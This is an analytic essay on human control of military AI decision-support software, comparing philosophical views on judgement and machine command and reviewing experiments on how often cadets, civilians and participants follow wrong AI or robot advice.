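The NATO research group described human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system's effects. Earlier NATO work had divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. A gun crew with a bare list has some freedom of choice and perhaps a few minutes. It cannot change how the software behaves, and it has almost none of the knowledge that the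 last three dimensions require.

Boardman and McNeish, like Wood, accept that people sometimes have to control a system by setting limits in advance, because communications may fail or the system may have to respond too quickly for a person to intervene. Trained judgement is still necessary in those cases, but the person who sets the limits has to exercise it before she knows what will happen.

China's position paper is about weapons and offers little evidence of how Chinese officers learn to use decision-support software. Since about 2015, however, the Chinese military's own newspaper has complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Mission command depends on these abilities. Public sources do not show whether China hopes to use AI to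 strengthen its officers' judgement or to make up for the lack of it.

### Wood and Rebera on practical judgement

Wood and Rebera base this view on Aristotle, who held that a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for and responds well, usually without working out the answer from rules.

Wood and Rebera argue that no one can put every morally relevant feature of a situation into rules. Their example is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is caught bathing or enjoying the sunshine. He is a lawful target, and software may correctly identify him as one, but a soldier may still hesitate to kill him. Philosophers disagree about whether killing him is permissible, but Wood and Rebera care more that someone notices the question. A rule to spare people who are bathing would not cover a man chasing his hat, whereas a person can notice such a detail without having looked for it.

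Wood and Rebera add that if engineers could write such features into a program, they probably would have done so. This argument is weak, because a neural network can learn to recognise faces from examples even though nobody can state the rules for doing so. It might similarly learn some of what makes soldiers hold their fire. Wood and Rebera argue more convincingly that no training can prepare a system for every factor that might affect a decision to kill, and that nobody can be sure which factors went into an opaque system's output.

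Their other main claim is that judgement is a finite resource. Tiredness, stress and too many decisions use it up, and a person who has run out starts to overlook things. Experienced people use less of it on each decision. Wood and Rebera conclude that a commander should not use an opaque system unless she expects to run out of judgement without it. Even then, she should first try simpler software or delegate some of the work.

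They imagine a commander watching an enemy mobilise near the border. She can handle the present threats, but could not also handle a second front or sabotage behind her lines. Her subordinates and superiors are equally busy, and her simpler software does not save enough effort. She might then let an opaque system analyse surveillance data, or let it select and engage targets by itself as long as they are incoming missiles or drones. This would leave her able to exercise judgement in decisions about people.

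An opaque system can also leave people less time to exercise judgement elsewhere. Suppose a targeting cell used to spend five hours a day finding targets, and software now finds them in minutes. If the software nominates so many targets that careful review takes seven hours a day, the cell has less time for its other decisions than before. By Wood and Rebera's own test, the commander should then reduce the number of nominations or stop using the software.

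They suggest that a commander who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, because otherwise she delegated more than she had to. This seems unwise. She cannot know in the morning how hard the day will be, and if she plans to use up her judgement by evening, she will have none left for a surprise attack at dusk. She has good reason to keep some in reserve, as she does with troops and ammunition.

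### Character as well as knowledge

Wood and Rebera think that training should build character. An analyst may know every published limit of a program and still approve bad targets because she will not admit that she is exhausted. She needs honesty to recognise her condition and courage to tell her commander. Wood and Rebera also list intellectual humility and an understanding of algorithms among the virtues she needs.

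Technical knowledge still matters in their account. A commander who does not know what mistakes a system might make, or how serious they could be, should not use it. If she knows a little, she should use it only in a small area, for a short time and on cautious settings. If she lacks the character to recognise her own limits, her superior should take the decision away from her. Armies already do this when they give a distressed soldier narrower orders.

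Using software can weaken the skills people need to check it. Wood and Rebera think their presumption against opaque systems reduces this danger, because commanders would keep making most decisions themselves, but they admit some danger remains. If a headquarters always hands over the same task first, its staff may lose the skill to do it, and Wood and Rebera know of no sure way to prevent this.

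ADP 6-0 advises commanders to let subordinates solve problems in training exercises, where mistakes do little harm, and to support them when they make mistakes in good faith. For decision-support software, exercises could include lists with planted errors and orders that stop making sense halfway through. If an officer punishes every trainee who questions a correct entry, the trainees will learn to stop questioning entries.

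### Judgement or bias

Critics can object that nobody can measure this kind of judgement. One officer rejects a target because something feels wrong, and another approves a strike because a man looks like a fighter. Both may sincerely call this judgement, although the second may only be expressing a prejudice. Supporters often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false, but one success is poor evidence of how often officers' intuitions are right.

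In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make decisions, published a paper on where they agreed. They concluded that expert intuition is dependable only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the intuition is right. A gunner who adjusts her aim after seeing where her shells land meets both conditions, but an analyst who never learns what her approved strikes hit lacks the feedback.

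Wood and Rebera accept that people are prone to automation bias, confirmation bias and a preference for action. They treat these as reasons to limit the use of opaque systems, but do not answer the objection directly. They would also use rules as a check. An officer whose intuition differs greatly from what the rules require should stop and consider whether she has missed something. They compare their approach to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because each layer of protection has holes but the holes do not line up. So they offer judgement as an addition to technical and institutional safeguards, not as a replacement for them.

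This reply is incomplete. The check works only when a rule applies, and Wood and Rebera value judgement most where no rule applies. They also rely on superiors, who have biases too, to notice which subordinates judge badly.

An army can also measure some of the results of judgement. Suppose software nominates 200 targets, of which 30 are wrong, and an officer rejects 30 nominations. If she chose them at random, only four or five would be wrong. If 20 are wrong, she has noticed errors that the software did not detect. Her decisions have cut the share of errors among the remaining targets from 15 per cent to about 6 per cent, though she has also rejected ten correct nominations. The army can learn this only by investigating the targets she rejected as well as those it attacked.

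Testers can look for bias by giving officers two versions of a file that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as a suspect's home village. If officers approve a strike more often for one village than the other, their judgement is at least partly prejudice. Researchers have also begun to measure whether military training helps people resist bad advice from machines.

Neither test can show whether an officer was right to spare the man who was bathing. No later discovery could prove her right or wrong, because everyone already knew he was an enemy soldier. The objection still has force here, and an army that gives its officers this discretion has to accept that some of them will use it badly. It can ask them to explain their decisions to colleagues afterwards. It can also let them use their discretion to hold back from a strike, but never to attack someone the rules protect.

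### Telling the crew why

Even an experienced gun crew can't judge strikes from four sets of coordinates alone, because training can't produce a sound intuition about a number on a screen. The crew should first ask headquarters what the strikes are for.

Suppose an officer answers that she has looked at the evidence, and that the locations hold rocket launchers that could hit a bridge friendly infantry will be crossing until six. The crew can now fire without knowing how the software found the launchers. The crew also knows that speed matters and that the strikes become less urgent once the infantry is across. If the last soldiers cross at half past five, the crew should pause and ask whether the officer still wants the remaining targets destroyed.

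The crew may also know something that headquarters does not. If a loader saw buses full of civilians stop near the third location an hour ago, the crew should hold its fire there and report the sighting, even though no rule covers buses. It should keep firing at the other launchers, because the infantry still needs protection.

The crew can continue on its own judgement if the radio fails after the officer has explained the purpose, but it should hold its fire if the radio fails before anyone has explained the list. ADP 6-0 tells subordinates to act when in doubt, but only within their commander's intent, which this crew does not know.

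The officer at headquarters has the harder decision, because she has the map, the footage and the plan. She should reject any target whose purpose she cannot state. If she has been approving lists all night and notices she is no longer really reading them, she should hand over to another officer or have the software send fewer.

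## The view that machines should direct soldiers

If software plans better than an officer does, soldiers could die because she refuses to use plans that nobody on her staff can explain. Some philosophers expect armies to respond by letting the software direct the soldiers.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, compare two kinds of human-machine team. In a centaur team, named for the mythical creature with a human head and torso on a horse's body, people make the decisions and machines carry them out. In a minotaur team, named for the creature with a bull's head on a man's body, software makes the decisions and people carry them out. Sparrow and Henschke predict that minotaur teams will win in many kinds of fighting, so armies will adopt them. They think the moral case for adopting them is strong, but they find parts of it "profoundly troubling" and do not go as far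 as recommending it.

### How software could come to command

The argument starts from the observation that machines are better at analysis and planning than at physical work. Computers mastered chess long before any robot could reliably find a coffee cup in a cluttered office, although early AI researchers had expected tasks such as chess to be harder. In war, software can combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to locate an enemy gun almost at once, while robots struggle to haul shells through mud or clear a building. On a warship, people will have to load weapons and service engines for years to come, but software could soon choose routes and rank targets. An army may therefore find it easier to replace officers than the soldiers who load its guns.

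Events since 2023 partly count against this. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade reported capturing Russian soldiers using only aerial drones and ground robots. People steered those machines remotely, so the team was closer to a centaur, in which humans direct machines. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that most of the tens of thousands of drones on Ukraine's front lines were remotely controlled. Robots can evidently take over some dangerous physical work before they can do it without human control.

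Speed gives armies a reason to replace officers with software. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that new weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, which would leave armies little choice but to hand many decisions to computers. Suppose an enemy launcher moves five minutes after it fires. A headquarters that takes six minutes to choose a gun and send it coordinates will be too late, but one with software that does this in a minute has a good chance of hitting the launcher. Once one army makes this change, its opponents have to follow or accept heavier losses. Sparrow and Henschke add that people will still have to move and load the guns, so they will do it at the software's direction.

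ARI, an American advocacy group, wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions. Its paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) identifies a weakness in the argument from speed. The conditions that make autonomy necessary are also the ones in which AI's technical fragility is most dangerous and operators are most prone to automation bias.

Software may also have more information about the battle than any soldier in it. An infantryman sees one street, while the software may combine his view with those of drones, satellites and other soldiers. Sparrow and Henschke argue that once such software is good enough, a soldier who follows his own judgement instead endangers himself and the people around him. If the software has assigned each squad a building, for example, a squad that enters a different one may walk into its comrades' fire.

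But software can be better on average and still be worth overriding in particular cases. Suppose it labels 1,000 people as hostile or harmless and gets 50 wrong, and a soldier overrides 40 of its labels. If 30 of those labels were wrong, he corrects 30 errors and adds 10, so the total falls to 30. If only 10 were wrong, he corrects 10 and adds 30, so the total rises to 70. Whether he should defer depends on how well he picks which labels to override, and he may pick well when he has seen something that no sensor recorded. The argument for deferring is strongest where the software has all of the soldier's information and more.

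Because of automation bias, a soldier whose headset marks a man in a doorway as a threat will rarely disagree. If a soldier ignores the software and a comrade dies, ignoring it starts to look reckless, and officers may begin to punish soldiers who do it. The advice then has what Sparrow and Henschke call the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders", even if nobody decided to put the software in command.

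### Warehouses, guns and headsets

Sparrow and Henschke's main civilian example is Amazon's warehouses. Products have no fixed place because software decides where to store each one so that workers can collect it quickly. Workers follow instructions on handheld devices and could not find the products without them. Long-haul truckers also follow routes that software assigns, while sensors monitor their speed and driving.

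Software can direct people much more easily in a warehouse than on a battlefield. Nobody is hiding the goods, and a worker who goes to the wrong shelf loses only a minute or so. The worker can also quit, whereas a soldier who walks away from a battle may go to prison.

Artillery is the closest military case. In 2022, press reports compared Ukraine's artillery software, GIS Arta, to the taxi app Uber because it matches each target with a suitable gun nearby. Sparrow and Henschke took these reports as a sign that armies were moving towards minotaurs, teams in which machines direct people. The American Maven Smart System also helps staff match weapons to targets. A person still formally approves each strike, but if that person almost never rejects one, the gun crew is already working in something close to a minotaur team.

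Sparrow and Henschke's infantry example was the US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset based on Microsoft's HoloLens that adds tactical data to a soldier's view. In January 2022, the Army asked companies about adding target detection, tactical predictions and a "digital battlefield assistant" to the headset. Sparrow and Henschke doubted that the AI would remain an assistant for long.

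Progress has been slow. Soldiers who tested early versions complained of headaches and nausea. The defence company Anduril took over the programme from Microsoft in 2025, and that September the Army hired Anduril and a smaller firm, Rivet, to build prototypes of a successor. The forecast that infantry squads would spend their days pursuing goals set by software therefore did not appear to have come true by 2026.

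### The case for handing over command

Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary risk. Software that tracks every friendly unit could prevent one from shelling another, and faster targeting gives the enemy less time to fire. If twelve soldiers would die in an assault planned by people and eight in one planned by software, a general who insists on the human plan needs a reason she could give to the families of the four additional dead. An army fighting for a just cause also has a moral reason to win, and Sparrow and Henschke expect teams directed by machines ("minotaurs") to beat teams directed by humans ("centaurs") before long.

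The claim about friendly fire needs evidence, because automation has caused such deaths too. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, partly because their operators did not understand how the automated system was working. After the second incident, the military effectively stopped using Patriot for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. An army would therefore have to measure casualties under both arrangements before relying on this argument.

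### Scharre's centaurs

Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, coined the term "centaur warfighting". In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) called machine intelligence "brittle", meaning that it can outperform people at a narrow task but often fails badly outside the conditions its programmers planned for. People are slower but adapt better, so he wanted them to command at the level of the mission and leave tasks that need speed and precision to machines. His model was "advanced chess", in which a person plays with the help of a chess program. The former world champion Garry Kasparov started it after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, and for some years a person and a program together could beat either one playing alone.

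The two sides disagree even about how to classify the American C-RAM, a radar-controlled gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It can fire without human help, but doctrine requires an operator to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre considers it a model centaur, but Sparrow and Henschke suspect it is a minotaur because the operator is unlikely to overrule it. An army could test this by adding false tracks to exercises, such as a friendly helicopter that the system labels as a rocket, and counting how often operators refuse to authorise fire.

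Scharre and Sparrow (2023) discussed their differences in *AI*, a US Army War College podcast. Scharre conceded that chess no longer supports his case, because programs are now so strong that a human partner gets in the way. (Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* still uses chess to defend human-led teams.) Scharre thought war was different because it has far more possibilities than a board game and gives an enemy more ways to be devious. Sparrow thought software might learn to command if simulations of war became realistic enough, but he worried about how anyone would know when it was reliable.

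Scharre and Sparrow disagreed mainly about how much choice armies will have. Scharre stressed that societies decide how to use a technology. China and the United States, for example, have made different choices about facial recognition. He also expected officers to hesitate over plans that look strange, even if they would work. Sparrow thought that an enemy's success with AI command, or just the fear of it, could force an army to adopt it too. Going back would be hard, because human generals lose skills they do not use. He called it a "sales pitch" to promise that machines will take over only the routine work.

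Neither Scharre nor Sparrow would hand every task over to machines. Scharre asked which tasks people should keep even if machines do them better, and Sparrow said that no machine should ever decide to start a war.

Scharre's forecast has since moved closer to Sparrow's. In the 2026 CNAS essay, he expects that people won't be able to supervise everything AI does in war, so they will be "forced to trust the AI system". He still wants people to stay in control, partly to stop wars from escalating. He told 80,000 Hours that a person can understand an instruction to defend themselves without starting a war, but he was unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences the same way. His argument now depends less on centaurs fighting better and more on which decisions people should keep, even if keeping them might make their forces less effective in battle.

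### Objections to machine command

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to an end. A commander who sends a platoon to draw enemy fire is using it as a means, but she can also respect its soldiers as people with lives of their own, for instance by refusing to risk them for a trivial gain. Software can weigh casualties heavily in its calculations, but it cannot respect anyone. Sparrow and Henschke worry that an AI general might use people as cannon fodder to clear the way for a powerful robot. Engineers can improve software that causes unnecessary deaths, but the Kantian objection applies even when the sacrifice makes military sense.

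Republican political philosophers, such as Philip Pettit, make a different objection. They think a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over him, even if that power is never used against him, as with a slave whose master is kind. Power is less arbitrary when those who hold it have to justify its use to the people under it. In an interview about their article, Sparrow and Henschke pointed out that software can produce what looks like a reason but does not vouch for it the way a person does when she explains a dangerous order.

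Many people also feel that giving machines authority to send soldiers to their deaths expresses the idea that machines matter more than people. Sparrow and Henschke take this intuition seriously but admit that it needs clarifying. Whether giving machines this authority expresses that idea seems to depend on whose interests the software serves. For example, an army that lets software direct stretcher-bearers because more of the wounded survive is hardly treating machines as more important than people.

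People who share these worries about minotaurs may also have to object to software that chooses which enemies to kill. Sparrow and Henschke argue that if it is wrong for software to send an army's own soldiers into danger, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to make that choice.

Machine command could also damage an army's standing with civilians. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke imagine a soldier at a checkpoint in an occupied town who says he is there because a computer sent him. Soldiers may be easier to persuade than civilians, since Lushenko reports that officer cadets can learn to trust minotaur warfare. But Henschke notes that people's trust in a system is not evidence that the system deserves it.

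### Whether human command is any different

Sparrow and Henschke respond to the Kantian and republican objections by arguing that human command raises the same problems. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their superiors arguably have arbitrary power over them. Military necessity sometimes requires a commander to give orders that she could not justify to her soldiers in terms of their own interests. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that the ethics of machine command does not look very different from the ethics of command in general.

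The argument that soldiers have consented to direction by machines is weak. Conscripts never agreed to serve, and a volunteer who agreed to obey officers has not agreed to obey software. An army could tell future volunteers that they will have to obey software, but those already serving would still not have consented.

A human superior can also be made to answer for her orders. A soldier can ask his lieutenant why she wants him to cross a field, and if she has no time to explain, an inquiry can ask her afterwards. A court can punish her if she acted criminally. Knowing this gives her a reason to be careful before she gives the order. Software has no career or freedom to lose. Sparrow said in the later podcast that computers will not feel regret, stand trial for war crimes or explain to a grieving relative why a son came home in a body bag. This difference weakens the parallel he and Henschke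 drew.

Defenders of machine command can point out that human accountability often fails, since generals rarely face trial for wasting their soldiers' lives. They can add that engineers can test software in ways that nobody can test an officer, by running the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed, and can withdraw the software if it sacrifices soldiers too readily.

However, people have to run those tests and act on the results. Machine command is accountable only if someone above the software can investigate its decisions, restrict it and answer for using it. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to place responsibility on a human further up the chain of command, and they hope human officers will command any AI squad leaders.

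The case for letting machines direct soldiers assumes that people cannot judge the software's decisions quickly or well enough. That is a problem for the argument, because if soldiers cannot do it, the officer above the software probably cannot either, and she would be answering for decisions she does not control. She can still limit the losses the software may accept and review the results of each operation. This gives her a fair amount of control over a program that assigns guns to targets, because she can compare results across hundreds of missions, but much less over a single assault that nobody can rerun. Obeying the software is therefore fairly similar to obeying a human commander when the directions are routine and an officer can suspend the software, but not when it sends people to probable death for reasons that no person can state or defend.

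### The gun crew under machine direction

Sparrow and Henschke do not write rules for soldiers, but their argument implies that the gun crew should obey the software if it has chosen targets better than human staff in these conditions and the army has put it in charge of directing fire. The crew should then fire at the four locations immediately, without waiting for a picture, a stated purpose or an officer's review of each target. It should also follow the order listed, because the software may have based the ranking on what forty other guns are doing. If the crew starts with the third target because it looks more important on the map, it may leave a launcher free to fire on friendly infantry.

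The crew cannot tell from their screen whether the software meets the first condition. Someone has to compare it with human staff beforehand and tell the crew that it did better. Without that comparison, the argument gives the crew no reason to prefer the software's judgement to an officer's.

The crew should also report anything that may be missing from the software's data. If the loader has seen the civilian buses near the third location, the crew should enter the sighting and fire at the other three while waiting for an updated list. If the new list still includes the third location, a strict supporter of machine command would have the crew fire, assuming the software has accounted for the buses. The crew cannot tell whether it has, and software has no legal authority to settle the doubt, so the crew should hold its fire there until an officer has investigated the sighting.

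## Whether people refuse bad advice in experiments

If the gun crew holds its fire at the third location, the officer who investigates the sighting must be willing to overrule the software. Most of the five views leave a gunner, an officer or a named commander free to refuse in the same way, and they assume that this person will refuse mainly when the direction is wrong. Researchers can test that assumption by deliberately giving people bad advice and counting how often they follow it.

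### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran such a test at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a little extra course credit.

Each cadet judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadet completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of the ten, the cadet answered, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep the first answer or switch. The message described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. The recommendations were right or wrong at random, so advisers described as extensively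 tested and trained were no more accurate than the others.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used data from 702 civilians in a 2022 survey that had used the same task in nine countries. All had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for a careful person to work out the answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
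| --- | --- | --- |
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent make both groups look more resistant to bad advice than they were. The 516 rounds seem to include every easier round in which a cadet received AI advice, whether right or wrong. (The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round involved the AI, which gives about 524.) The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so cadets could follow bad advice in only about 258. Dividing the 20 errors by 258 instead of 516 gives about 8 per cent, and the same correction for the civilians gives about 18 per cent.

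The last row of the table comes from a regression, a statistical model that compared cadets with civilians while holding constant their age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Kahn and colleagues fitted it only to rounds with wrong advice, so its percentages are about twice as high. These are the relevant figures for how often a person will follow a machine's mistake. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, but they do not overlap.

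The table also counts only errors made by switching. It leaves out a cadet who misidentified the aircraft at the start and then received wrong advice that agreed with him, because he had no reason to switch. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as good, cadets finished with the right answer in roughly 69 of every 100 rounds with wrong advice, and civilians in roughly 34. These figures give a rough idea of *d*, the fraction of a machine's errors that a human check catches, and suggest that even cadets with a picture in front of them would have missed almost a third of those errors.

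### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues count failing to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion. They conclude that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not reduce this reluctance.

The counts do not really support that conclusion. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 cases of "aversion" make up nearly nine in ten of them. Most of those cadets had probably already identified the aircraft correctly, so the AI agreed with them and they had nothing to change. Counting them as averse to the algorithm makes little sense. A fair measure would include only people who were wrong at first and then received a correction, but the published counts do not separate them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they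 distrust the adviser.

The cadets did pay attention to the adviser's description. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The civilians of the same age switched about equally often in both cases. (The paper's tables give much higher overall rates of switching than its text, 14 per cent against 6.5 for cadets, and it does not explain why. Cadets switched less than civilians on either set of figures.)

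Supporters of proven reliability want soldiers to respond to test records, but the record in this experiment was fictitious, and the cadets had no way to find that out. An army that tells its troops a system is well tested will probably get more compliance, whether or not the claim is true.

### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets did better because of their training at West Point, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets take courses on warfighting and on working with AI, and expect to use such systems in combat. They were enthusiastic about AI's benefits but, unlike the civilians, tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people.

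The paper's regression counts against part of this explanation, because after controlling for who was a cadet, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. If the training helped, the decision-making training may have been responsible rather than the lessons about AI. West Point also selects its students, and cadets may have tried harder on a test from their own academy than members of the public did on an online survey. A stronger design would test the same cadets before and after a course, or assign the course at random.

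The three years between the two surveys also matter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the cadets had lived with chatbots for longer when surveyed than the civilians had. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft by shape needs no knowledge of AI and that the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. The first point is sound, but the experiment measures willingness to take an AI's advice, which chatbots could well have changed in either direction. The cadets, aged about 22, also have not spent years approving targets as serving officers have, and nobody knows whether such experience makes people more or less careful.

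A larger study does suggest that knowledge of AI matters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the full survey from which the 702 civilians came, covering about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz answers, experience and general familiarity. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with somewhat higher scores, then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

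The curve does not establish that interpretation. It counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate is not necessarily over-trust. Its upper end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran to nearly 0.9, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The better evidence concerns people who had done badly in practice. When an algorithm offered them advice, their accuracy in using it rose with their background in AI, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

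Research with chatbots suggests the opposite. RealKM (2025) describes two studies, with 240 and 452 participants, in which people used AI on logic problems from the American law-school admission test. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, apparently about the same research, reports that everyone tended to overestimate their performance, and that people who knew more about AI overestimated theirs more. Someone who thinks an answer produced with AI is excellent has little reason to check it, although overrating one's own work is different from accepting a bad recommendation. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* says that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by it. The West Point regression did not find this effect.

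An army should therefore not assume that a short course on AI will make its operators better at refusing bad advice. The course might take them from knowing nothing about AI to the middle of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, where people trust it too much.

### Advice about simulated killing

People deferred to advice far more often in an experiment where they had nothing to check it against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to imagine operating an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images of places for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then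 chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as real, according to UC Merced's *Study*.

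In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67.3 per cent. Their decisions about firing changed about as often. First answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 65.0 per cent in the second. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and to 41.3 per cent in the second, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

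Making the robot more humanlike had only a small effect on how often participants reversed themselves. They did so in 65.1 per cent of disagreements even when the adviser was a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Their view of its competence mattered more. People who rated the robot as intelligent deferred to it more readily, and in the second experiment participants on average rated its ability at the task well above their own.

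The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot was accurate. Given that belief, their behaviour was fairly reasonable. Suppose a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with the two making errors independently. The probability that the robot is right and the participant wrong is then 0.8 × 0.28, or about 0.22, and the probability of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.72, or about 0.14. The participant should therefore expect the robot to be right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements.

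Participants had little chance to discover that the robot's advice was random, because nobody told them which answers were right. They also could not reliably tell from how often it disagreed with them. It did so in about six of the 12 trials, and a robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would have done so in four or five. Analysts who get no feedback on their strikes are in a similar position.

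Participants showed some caution, but they still reversed too many of their better judgements. They were less likely to change their answer if they had first identified civilians rather than enemies, or if their first answer was right. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had also been more confident at the start (66 out of 100) than those who changed it (49).

Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real military targeting, and their participants were students and members of the public. The rates are also not directly comparable with West Point's, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the cases in which the robot disagreed. But the gap between 8 per cent and about 60 per cent is too large for the counting alone to explain. Apart from the difference in participants, the most likely reason is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again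 and compare it with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The gun crew has less to go on than either group, because it has no memory of the target.

### Following a robot out of a building

Both experiments offered people advice, but Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested something closer to a direction. They had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit they had not used before. They could follow it or leave the way they had come in.

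All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette said the team had expected some people, but not all, to trust the robot. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the door they had come in through.

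The result is striking because these people had seen the robot perform poorly and knew another way out. But following it was not obviously foolish in the main experiment. The robot pointed to a real exit, and people may have assumed that the building's managers had put it there for emergencies. Some may have guessed that the smoke was fake. Because no comparison group was directed by a human guide or an ordinary sign, the experiment cannot show whether people trust robots in particular or would follow anything that looks official when an alarm sounds.

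Wagner (2024) summarizes later work on evacuations in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* and again reports that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. Wagner co-authored both the evacuation study and the drone study, so an independent replication of either would be valuable.

### What serving officers say

Most studies of experienced officers have surveyed them about AI, which is easier to arrange than watching them use it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people respond to descriptions with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their answers. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he varied nine attributes of a technology, covering how forces use it, what results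 it produces and who oversees it.

Officers said they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, stayed under some human control and was subject to international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. He also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers considered broadly similar factors.

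The survey shows which features officers think should matter, but not whether they would notice that one was missing, or act on its absence at the end of a long shift. The officers had time to read and compare descriptions, and their answers had no consequences. Holbrook's participants might also have said beforehand that they would not let a random robot choose whom to kill.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve the use of systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. If he is right, a subordinate who receives an order based on a machine's output cannot infer that the officer who gave it trusted the machine. She may have approved its use because her superiors expected her to.

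### What the results mean for the five views

These experiments most support the demand for understanding, at least in its weaker form, which requires separate evidence about the target. People resisted wrong advice best when they could check it against something in front of them. A formal right to refuse helped Holbrook's participants very little, even though the robot had reminded them that the decision was theirs. But cadets who could see the aircraft also made errors, so evidence on the screen does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. Other experiments address whether the software's own explanations would help.

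The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, which gives limited support to the case for trained judgement. Nobody has shown that training caused the difference. The task also had only three visual features and one right answer, so it involved little of what Wood and Rebera mean by judgement and nothing like the decision facing the soldier who hesitates to shoot a man who is bathing.

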